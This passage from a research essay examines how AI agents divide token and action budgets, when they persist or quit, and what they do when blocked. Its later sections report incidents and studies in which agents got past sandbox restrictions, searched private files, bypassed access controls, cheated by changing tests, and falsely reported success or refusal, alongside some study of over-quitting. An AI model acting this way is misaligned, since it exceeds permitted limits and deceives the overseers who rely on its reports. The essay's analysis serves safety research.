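The penalty $\alpha$ is 3, and its duration $\beta$ is 600 tokens. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by about 20, so a word with a 20% chance of coming next drops to about 1.2%. After 600 tokens, the model can switch freely again.

With the penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on a 30-problem competition rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 gained one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea instead gave 72.4%. As with the broken search tool, changing the mechanism worked better than changing the instructions.

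The penalty resembles a longer flight between bushes, which gives a bird a reason to stay where it is. But it discourages a model from leaving bad ideas as much as good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes more selectively. A second model scores each idea as the first model leaves it, and if the score is high enough, the harness rewinds to the point before the switch and prompts the first model to explore the idea further. The reported gains reach 23 points, but they are hard to trust. The accuracies are supposed to be averages over 32 responses, yet all ten accuracies reported for the method on the two 30-problem tests correspond to a whole number of problems solved, as they would if each came from a single run.

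Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained the model itself in *SteadyThought*. They identified where it changed direction by looking for phrases such as "another way" and sudden rises in its uncertainty about the next token. They then made it continue with the idea it had dropped, suppressing words that signal a switch, until it reached an answer. If the answer was right, they trained the model to prefer this continuation to what it had originally written after switching. They discarded examples where the answer was wrong.

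The following changes are averages over three math tests and one coding test, relative to the unmodified model:

| Model | Accuracy, 2025 penalty | Tokens, 2025 penalty | Accuracy, selective training | Tokens, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.50 points | −1.3% | +1.85 points | −30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.75 points | −1.2% | +4.00 points | −34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.20 points | −0.1% | +2.30 points | −19.3% |
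| Qwen3-32B | +0.05 points | +0.8% | +2.93 points | −20.4% |

Every training example rewarded persistence, so the method could have made models persist with wrong ideas. Peng and colleagues checked this by starting two models with a wrong idea. After training, the smallest model reached the right answer 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. Both used about 30% fewer tokens. Selective training therefore seems to remove pointless switches while leaving models able to abandon a bad start. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may already switch less wastefully.

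### Learning when to stop thinking

Reasoning models also keep going after they have settled on an answer. In *SETTLE*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and asked for a short answer each time. In 88% of Qwen3-4B's solutions to a standard math test, the model settled on a correct answer early and never changed it, typically about a fifth of the way through.

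They then trained the model to stop reasoning once its answer had settled. It used 40% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Capping the original model at 4,096 tokens worked much worse, since it used slightly more tokens on average than the trained model and got only 87.7% right. The training treats settled wrong answers the same way, so a model may also learn to stop on a mistake, which is reasonable if more reasoning wouldn't have corrected it.

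*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) applied a similar idea to the thinking an agent does before each action. A small second model reads the agent's reasoning as it appears and cuts it off when more thought seems unlikely to improve the action enough to justify the tokens. In a simulated online shop, Qwen3.8-27B used 42% fewer reasoning tokens with this method and succeeded about as often (42.8% of tasks, compared with 43.0% without it). The method shortens the thinking but doesn't end the task, so an agent could still send useless queries until its budget ran out.

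The closest of these methods to an opportunity-cost rule comes from Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*. They trained a small addition to a reasoning model that forecasts how likely the model is to be right after any given number of further tokens. For each number $t$, the net value of continuing is

$$N(t) = \text{expected improvement after } t \text{ tokens} - \lambda t$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The model should continue if $N(t)$ is positive for some $t$. Suppose the price is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. If another 1,000 tokens would improve the chance of a right answer by only 0.01, they aren't worth buying by themselves. But if 8,000 tokens would improve it by 0.30, the model gains 0.14 points overall by continuing. Like McNamara's rule, this method can wait for a payoff that comes late. It used up to 26% less compute than fixed cutoffs at the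 same accuracy.

The user chooses $\lambda$, which should be the shadow price when several questions draw on one budget.

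## Tests of how language models divide one budget among several tasks

An agent with only one question to answer can't use its spare actions on anything else, so researchers have to decide how much to penalize their use. They can measure the opportunity cost when several tasks share one budget. To do this, they run each task alone to see how often a model solves it with different numbers of tokens or actions, then calculate what those tokens or actions would have achieved on the other tasks.

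Suppose an agent has ten actions and three tasks worth one point each, which take 2, 4 and 10 actions. If it divides the actions equally, each task gets about three, and it can finish only the shortest. If it divides them in proportion to the tasks' lengths, the tasks get 1.25, 2.5 and 6.25 actions, and it finishes none. The best plan is to do the two shorter tasks and skip the third.

A shadow price leads to this plan without a search through every combination. Any price between 0.10 and 0.25 points per action will do. At 0.15, the calculation is:

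| Actions needed | Value | Charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The price replaces the background rate in McNamara's rule, so a task should get part of the budget if its best attainable rate is above the price. Unlike the background rate, the price isn't an average. The best plan earns two points with six actions, or 0.33 per action, and an agent that used this average as its cutoff would wrongly refuse the four-action task. An average works for a forager because it can replace each patch it leaves with another like it, but this agent has only one two-action task.

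The right opportunity cost per action also depends on the budget. With 16 actions the agent could finish every task, so the opportunity cost should fall below 0.10. With three, it should rise above 0.25. When there are only a few indivisible tasks, it is only a cutoff for choosing tasks and doesn't measure the value of one more action. The best plan here leaves four of the ten actions unused, and an eleventh would add nothing because the remaining task needs ten. Unused actions matter less when hundreds of tasks share a budget.

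### A common price for reasoning

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, use a price to divide tokens among hundreds of math questions. Their method, CLEAR, assumes that returns to reasoning are S-shaped. Very short answers are nearly always wrong, then accuracy rises steeply, and eventually further tokens add little or even do harm. The value of spending $t$ tokens on a question is zero up to a threshold $\tau$, and after that it is

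$$\phi(t) = \alpha\,(t-\tau)\,e^{-\beta(t-\tau)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply the value rises and $\beta$ how soon it levels off.

If one more token would add more to one question than to another, moving a token between them would raise the total. At the best division, the last token therefore adds the same amount to every funded question, and that amount is the price $\lambda$:

$$\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-\tau)}\left[1-\beta(t-\tau)\right] = \lambda$$

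This condition doesn't count the tokens that a question uses before it reaches its threshold. CLEAR therefore also requires $\phi(t) > \lambda t$, and allocates no tokens to a question that fails this test.

In an invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.02, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the price is 0.001 per token. The model should stop working on a funded question about 88 tokens past its threshold, when the answer's value is 0.73. If the threshold is 200 tokens, the whole answer costs 0.29 and is worth funding. If the threshold is 700, the answer costs 0.79, which is more than its value, so CLEAR abandons the question even though the value would have risen just as steeply past the threshold.

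CLEAR finds the price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. It tries the price in the middle of the range and adds up the tokens that all the questions would use at that price. If the total exceeds the budget, it tries a higher price. Otherwise, it tries a lower one.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 questions with the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the budget averaged 256 tokens per question:

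| Mix of questions | Equal shares | Shares proportional to predicted length | Shortest predicted first | CLEAR | True lengths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 | 0.6 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 19.0 |
| Mostly easy | 9.0 | 1.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 42.2 |
| Mostly hard | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| Easy and hard, few in between | 4.4 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 26.4 |

Wan and colleagues describe the gain over equal shares as up to threefold. The ratios calculated from these figures are even larger, though the starting points are very low. Answering the questions with the shortest predicted answers first, until the budget ran out, worked almost as well as CLEAR, so most of the benefit comes from skipping questions with long predicted answers and little from the exact shape of the curve.

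The gain shrinks when tokens are plentiful, to at most 1.4 points at 2,048 tokens per question. It was also small for a larger model, Qwen3-30B, at 0.6 to 2.4 points with 1,024 tokens per question. On the mostly hard questions, a cruder rule that dropped the harder half of the batch scored 9.8%, compared with 8.6% for CLEAR.

### What depends on predicting difficulty

CLEAR uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every question, so its choices depend on the predicted thresholds. A small separate model, trained on the lengths of earlier solutions, predicts these thresholds from the text of each question. When Wan and colleagues added random noise to the predictions, accuracy fell but stayed higher than when the budget was split equally.

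They argue that the price compensates for errors in the predicted lengths, so the predictor mainly has to rank the questions correctly. That seems only partly right. If an agent thought the three tasks in the earlier example took 1, 2 and 5 actions, it would rank them perfectly but divide the budget among all three, leaving most of them with too little to finish. Language models do make this kind of mistake. Lin and colleagues found that agents underestimate what they will need, and that the agents' single-figure estimates change between the first turn and later ones. A harness could correct a steady bias by comparing past estimates with actual use, but estimates that keep changing would be harder to correct.

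Predictions can also make results worse if the agent never refuses a task. Dividing tokens in proportion to predicted length did worse than dividing them equally in all four batches, because most of the tokens went to long questions that the agent still failed to answer correctly.

### Contests under a shared budget

CLEAR divides the budget before the work begins. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide a budget themselves as they work. It used 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without difficulty labels. Models worked either without tools and with a limit on tokens, or with tools and a limit on actions. The limit was 20% or 80% of what the same model used when unrestricted.

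The researchers also ran every problem alone, five times at each of five spending levels. From these results they calculated the division of the contest budget that would give the highest expected score, which they call the oracle. They compared the oracle with six models across two settings, two budgets and three subjects, making 72 comparisons. The oracle did better than the model in 71 of them and tied in the other, where Claude Opus 4.8 solved mathematics problems with tools on the tight budget. Without tools, the oracle beat the models by an average of 1.16 right answers out of six.

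The oracle is a useful yardstick, but an agent couldn't follow it, because it needs 25 earlier runs of every problem and a record of which ones succeeded. Those runs would use far more computation than the contest itself. The oracle also isn't a strict upper limit, because it deducts a full spending level from the budget even when the model finishes early, whereas a real agent could use what is left on another problem.

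Luck also inflates the oracle's results, because the oracle chooses among success rates measured over only five runs. If a problem's true chance of success were 40% at each of three levels within the budget, the highest of the three measured rates would average about 58%. The oracle's wins in 71 of 72 comparisons are therefore less impressive than they sound, though luck is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. For example, on the tight budget without tools, GPT-5.5 solved 0.34 abstract reasoning problems per contest and the oracle solved 1.94.

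Splitting the budget equally is a less demanding standard. At the looser budget without tools, it beats three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This comparison also favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 runs solved it within a sixth of the budget.

More direct evidence also suggests that models divide budgets badly. Without tools, they solved the last problem less often than the first in every series, even though the order was random. On the tight budget, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%. Prompt length doesn't explain much of the gap. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, with a generous budget, their success rate fell by about one percentage point on average.

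The models made different errors depending on the budget. When it was tight, most models missed problems mainly because they had spent the budget on other problems, which accounted for 95% of Hy-3's misses and 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's. When it was looser, four of the six missed problems mainly because they stopped after partial progress. Telling a model to be more persistent could therefore help when the budget is looser but hurt when it is tight.

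Models also differed a great deal in how far they fell short of the oracle. With tools, Qwen3.7-Max fell short by 6% to 14%, and Hy-3 by 47% to 81%. General ability didn't predict these shortfalls. Models with similar scores on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks differed in their shortfalls about as much as models with dissimilar scores.

### Ten actions on one problem

In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six problems and began with Problem C. It used five actions to write and rewrite its program and three to repair files and fix compilation errors. The ninth action produced a program that compiled, and the tenth ran a sample test. The program was wrong, and the agent had not attempted the other problems, so it scored zero.

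When given each problem on its own, the same model had solved four of those other problems in two actions each and Problem C in three. Solving all five would have taken eleven actions, one more than it had. If it had attempted only problems that returned at least some minimum number of points per action, any minimum between 0.33 and 0.50 would have led it to attempt the other four and skip C from the start.

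The agent couldn't have known in advance how many actions each problem would take, but it could have reconsidered once C had taken more than a few. By the ninth action, leaving C would have gained little, because the two remaining actions were enough for only one other problem. Checking is more useful early, when more actions are left for other problems.

### Fixed schedules

Wang and colleagues tried two simple rules that could prevent such a run. Under the coverage rule, an agent had to spend one action on every problem before it could spend a second on any. The other version added a limit on checking: once the agent had a stable answer, it could check it only once more unless it changed the answer. Three models used these rules with tools on the tight budget. The table shows right answers per contest:

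| Model | Subject | No rule | Coverage | Coverage and limited checking | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| | Programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| | Programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
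| Hy-3 | Mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| | Programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| | Abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of the nine rows, but each of the three approaches was best in three. Coverage helped every model with programming, probably because a compiler or a test quickly shows whether an attempt is promising. In mathematics, a single action may use up budget without revealing much. These gains came from real runs, so a harness could obtain them, unlike the oracle's scores.

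A model that can divide a budget in an abstract problem may still fail to do so in practice. *AllocBench* (2026) tests whether models invest in building a tool when they don't know how often they will reuse it. Every frontier model tested followed a deliberate policy when the problem was abstract, but none did when it had to write the scripts. Training a Qwen model to choose optimally in the abstract version didn't carry over to the version with scripts. A designer who tests an agent's judgment with hypothetical questions could overestimate how well it will spend a real budget.

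### One long run or many short attempts

An agent can also divide its budget among several attempts at the same task. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared ways of doing this on 216 programming problems, with limits of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. For the same money or number of calls, separate single-call attempts solved more problems than one long agent run or three shorter runs.

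They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$. A budget $C$ pays for $C/c$ attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^{C/c}$$

For a fixed budget, the chance that every independent attempt fails is smallest for the method with the highest value of $-\ln(1-p)/c$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $c$ is its cost. If a single call costs 5 cents and succeeds 10% of the time, the value is 2.1 per dollar. If an agent run costs 1 dollar and succeeds 80% of the time, it is 1.6. With 2 dollars, forty calls would succeed at least once 98.5% of the time, and two agent runs would do so 96% of the time.

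The same rule can show when to restart. On one problem that Dong and Shigida examined closely, the agent's cost grew roughly with the square of the number of calls, because each call had to process a longer history. Beyond some length, it was better to start over. A harness could use the rule to drop an approach and keep working on the task.

The result may not extend far beyond programming contests. A judge identified any correct program without using up the budget, which favors a method that submits many programs. The problems were also self-contained, whereas an agent that restarts in a large codebase has to read the code again. And if the model lacks the key idea, it may fail every time, so the attempts aren't independent.

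### Commitment to failing goals

An agent might also spend badly by putting more into a failing course of action because of what it has already invested. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment in people. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested for it in OpenAI's o4-mini with 6,500 trials of a business exercise. The model put 10 million dollars into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another 20 million.

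When the model acted alone, it gave its original choice an average of 14.41 million after good results and 4.65 million after bad ones. It gave slightly more, 5.18 million, to a predecessor's choice that had failed. People in the original version of the experiment, by contrast, invested most when their own choice had failed.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. The copies favored the failing division in 46.2% of trials when one only advised the other, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The second figure needs replication because the paper's averages for this experiment are inconsistent. The paper reports that the consumer products division, one of the two, received an average share of 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, but only 0.49 overall, even though the groups were almost the same size.

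In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost error, since the executive also held stock options tied to the division and so had a selfish reason to support it. Barkett and colleagues didn't test the same decision without these pressures.

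Other tests with written scenarios give conflicting results on sunk costs. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any of twelve conditions, with 160 responses per condition. It also cites similarly negligible effects across eight models. Newer models may have improved, or they may answer textbook questions correctly but still make the error in long tasks.

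A game that requires repeated choices is a better test. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had models fill fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each turn offered a different number of each animal. A player who switched animals lost the contents of the current net, but the offers sometimes changed so much that switching was still better.

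The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. The best value is zero, and a positive value means the player persists too long.

| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
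| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, switched too readily. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose a poor alternative more often. Gemini's resemblance to people may mean little, as the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

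In the main experiment of Molinaro and colleagues, players chose which of six potions to try to brew, with no assigned goal. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so about 93% of the time. GPT-5 mostly repeated a recipe it had already mastered and succeeded on 87% of its attempts, while Claude kept trying a potion it couldn't make and succeeded on only 7%. The two would look equally persistent in a harness that tracked only how often an agent changed tasks, but also tracking whether attempts succeeded could tell them apart.

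## What persistent agents do when they are blocked

An AI agent that spends too long on a blocked task wastes its budget. More seriously, once its ordinary options have failed, it may try things the user never meant to allow, such as searching private files or getting around an access restriction.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that should contain an agent's actions. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

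In one test, the model looked for faster ways to train a small language model. The company had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it found a way past the restrictions and published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

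Persistence was only one of the causes. The model had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones, and OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. But an agent that made the same mistake but quit after ten minutes would not have published anything.

The company paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It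 then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

None of these measures required the model to quit sooner. OpenAI values persistence because it lets models solve difficult, open-ended problems, and this model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. A short time limit might have prevented the upload, but it would probably have stopped the work on the conjecture too.

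The company doesn't say how often the model misbehaved, so we can't tell from its account how common the problem is. But other researchers have seen similar behavior. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to force their way past obstacles when a careful human assistant would have paused or asked for help. The research nonprofit METR investigated a more serious case, in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in attacks on the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Albergotti, *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, 2026).

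### Ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how often everyday errors lead agents to behave unsafely. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address, and simulated one of seven errors. Nobody attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, or 64.9%, the agent did at least one thing that the researchers' grading system rated as medium or high severity. These runs averaged two such behaviors each. Agents searched unrelated files, got around access restrictions, revealed private content, emailed strangers, and claimed success they had not achieved. The agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports. Some of the omitted behaviors were plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviors they had carried out successfully.

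The rate depended heavily on the error. The table covers the 1,920 runs outside a small pilot with Claude:

| Error | Runs | Runs with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses access because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| File is missing from the computer | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read the file | 180 | 80.0% |
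| Web address doesn't exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page loads without some of the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| Script needs software that isn't installed | 180 | 10.6% |

In the two scenarios with low rates, the agent could honestly answer at least part of the user's question. For example, the user in the script scenario had asked whether a particular step ran, and the agent could answer that it hadn't. In the other five, the agent had little to report except failure. The scenarios also differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that agents behave better when they have an acceptable way to finish.

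The errors clearly contributed to unsafe behavior, since the same grading system found only three unsafe behaviors in 406 successful runs without an error, and rated just one of them above low severity. Among runs with errors, those with unsafe behavior were also longer. Longer runs may give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, but unsafe actions also add steps, so this correlation is weak evidence that persistence was the cause.

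Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and saw unsafe behavior at every level. Some kinds, including getting around access restrictions, generally became more common as effort increased.

The pilot tested persistence more directly by having Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the same tasks 40 times in its normal mode and 40 times in a mode that makes it continue until it meets a goal. The researchers counted 39 medium- or high-severity behaviors in normal mode and 52 in the persistent mode. About two-thirds of the behaviors succeeded in each mode, so the persistent mode seems to have led to more attempts without making each one more effective. The difference in counts could easily be due to chance. Even if the behaviors were all independent, a gap this large would arise about one time in five, and behaviors within a run are not independent.

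One of the persistent runs still shows how such a mode can cause harm. The agent reached a network block, stopped, and noted it. When the mode prompted it to continue, it found a way around the block and went on searching for a dataset that had never existed.

A limit on steps would be a crude safeguard, because the length of a run is a poor guide to whether the agent is about to do something unsafe. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every run after three steps would have prevented 70% of meltdowns, their term for these failures, but would also have cut short half of the successful runs without errors. A ten-step limit would have prevented 20% of meltdowns and cut short 11% of those successful runs.

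### What counted as unsafe

The language model GPT-5.4 mini graded the runs. Human experts checked 260 behaviors from GPT-5 and agreed with 96.5% of the grader's labels and 89.2% of its severity ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 runs in which GPT-5.4 mini had found a meltdown, and agreed on 82% of them. If the other 18% were false positives, the same share held across all flagged runs, and GPT-5.4 mini had missed no meltdowns, the overall rate would fall from 64.9% to about 53%.

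The definition of unsafe behavior is a bigger source of doubt. It covers drafting an email to a website's owner without sending it, and advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarize a file it couldn't read, on a computer that granted administrator rights without a password. Trying to use those rights counted as at least medium severity, although some users would have wanted the agent to try. The 64.9% therefore measures questionable behavior, and the rate of serious harm is probably much lower.

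One incident during the study's setup did have serious consequences, though. An agent looking for a missing file read through the website owner's other public files, one of which contained an AI safety test with questions about dangerous subjects. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

### Desperation and repeated failure

Other researchers have looked inside models to find out why they cheat when they can't succeed. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude that correspond to 171 emotion concepts, including "desperate". The "desperate" pattern was more likely to be active when Claude cheated on impossible coding tasks, for example by changing the tests its code had to pass. When the researchers artificially activated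 the pattern, Claude cheated in situations where it normally wouldn't.

The same pattern isn't always harmful. It also became active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its budget. Claude then reasoned that it should be efficient and continued with the remaining tasks, which is a sensible response to a rising opportunity cost.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied a related state in three open models and measured how it changed during a run. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano. Some of the tasks went well and others went badly, but none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The direction that represents a task going badly is

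$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{badly}} - \bar{h}_{\text{well}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over one kind of story. To steer a model, they changed its activations $h$ while it worked:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the "going badly" state and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it.

The state tracked failure fairly well. When the researchers told a model how many times its fix had failed the tests, the state grew stronger with the count, up to about ten failures. Changing the test duration given in the same message had no comparable effect.

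When Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding tasks, the state rose over the ten turns before the model first cheated, then fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. The state hardly changed in runs where the model never cheated. However, in 73% of those runs it at some point reached the level at which the model began cheating in other runs, so cheating did not start at a fixed level.

Steering changed how often Qwen3.6-27B cheated. The researchers weakened the state on a task where the model nearly always cheated, and strengthened it on one where it cheated less often:

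| $\alpha$ | Cheating on the first task | Cheating on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

Weakening a separate "desperation" direction with $\alpha = -0.25$ also reduced cheating on the first task, but only to 64%. A random direction had no effect.

At −0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to pass, but it cheated less because it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. At +0.25, it gave up on honest fixes sooner. In this experiment, more persistence with honest fixes made the model safer, because the danger came when it abandoned them but still pursued the goal. A signal that makes an agent leave a failing approach could therefore cause harm if the agent has no acceptable alternative, such as reporting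 that the task is impossible.

Weakening the state too much caused a different problem. At −0.5, the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly said that a test had passed just after reading that it had failed. An agent in that condition couldn't apply any leaving rule that depends on recognizing failure.

The results were less consistent in the other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, weakening the state reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a different set of problems, but strengthening it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the cheating rate on one task but not on another, where the instructions did not make clear whether the shortcut was forbidden. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that their effective doses in Qwen were about ten times larger than the natural rise in the state before a cheat. Natural changes in the state probably explain only part of why models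 cheat.

### What steering can show about feeling

In a steering experiment, researchers keep the task the same and change the model's internal activity. If the model then cheats more often, the intervention caused the increase. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a pattern of internal activity and cheating, because a difficult task could produce both.

But the experiment doesn't show that the model feels anything. Warming a thermostat's sensor turns off the heating, which shows that the sensor controls the heating without showing that the thermostat feels warm. "Desperate" describes the kind of text or situation in which a pattern is active and the behavior the pattern encourages. The Transmitter reports that Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that Claude has feelings like ours. The steering results don't rule out such feelings either, because a pattern could affect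 behavior in the same way with or without any experience.

Whether the model has feelings matters less for preventing cheating than whether it has a better option. Researchers have tested this by giving agents permission to quit.

### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models in 144 scenarios with simulated tools. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

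Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said that the agent could quit at any time, and the third listed situations in which it had to quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. These are the changes from the instructions that didn't mention quitting:

| Models | Instructions | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
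|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 | 10% |
| Average of all 12 | Must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 | 25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Must quit in listed situations | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | Must quit in listed situations | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Must quit in listed situations | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Must quit in listed situations | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

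Permission to quit, on its own, helped much less than explicit instructions. The average loss in helpfulness was small, but it varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its original score of 1.16 out of 3. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks and lost almost nothing, probably because its attempts hadn't been very helpful to begin with. It scored only 1.05 when its instructions didn't mention quitting.

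Quitting also sacrificed unusually little here because the scenarios were designed around unclear requests. The study therefore can't show how many clear, safe tasks an agent would abandon under the same instructions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured both kinds of error but didn't test whether permission to quit reduces them. They built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, for example because two records contradict each other or a necessary tool fails. An agent that always declined would get half the tasks right but never both in a pair.

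Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well but, unlike Gemini, was slightly better at declining than at acting.

Some of the problems became visible only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures to decline these tasks, the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output and carried on. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly kept searching after it judged search results useless. It also matters when an agent decides to stop. Several agents canceled a flight before noticing that the user's requirements for the new booking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all runs on tasks that agents should have declined, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had declined.

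### Asking a person for help

Most of this research concerns unclear or contradictory requests, but the incidents at OpenAI involved obstacles. In September 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* noted that no study had yet measured both whether agents stop and whether they overstep their limits. A month later, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both for coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop*.

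The researchers took bugs that the agents could normally fix and added an obstacle to each. Some obstacles would clear if the agent tried again. Others, such as a source folder that the agent had no right to change, required outside help. For each obstacle that required help, the researchers defined what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence to stop. With the locked folder, the agent had to see an edit fail and then either check who owned the folder or fail to change its permissions.

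Eight models attempted each task with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person. When the obstacle required outside help and the tool was absent, agents collected enough evidence to recognize that they were blocked in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls. In 3.89% of these runs, they did something unsafe after that point, such as trying to read protected credentials or disabling a test.

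When agents had the handoff tool and instructions to use it, the share of runs with such behavior fell to 0.68%, and agents made only 17.5 calls after they had enough evidence. If every call carried the same risk, shorter runs alone would have reduced the rate only to about 1.75%. Either later calls are riskier, or agents behave differently when they have an acceptable way to stop.

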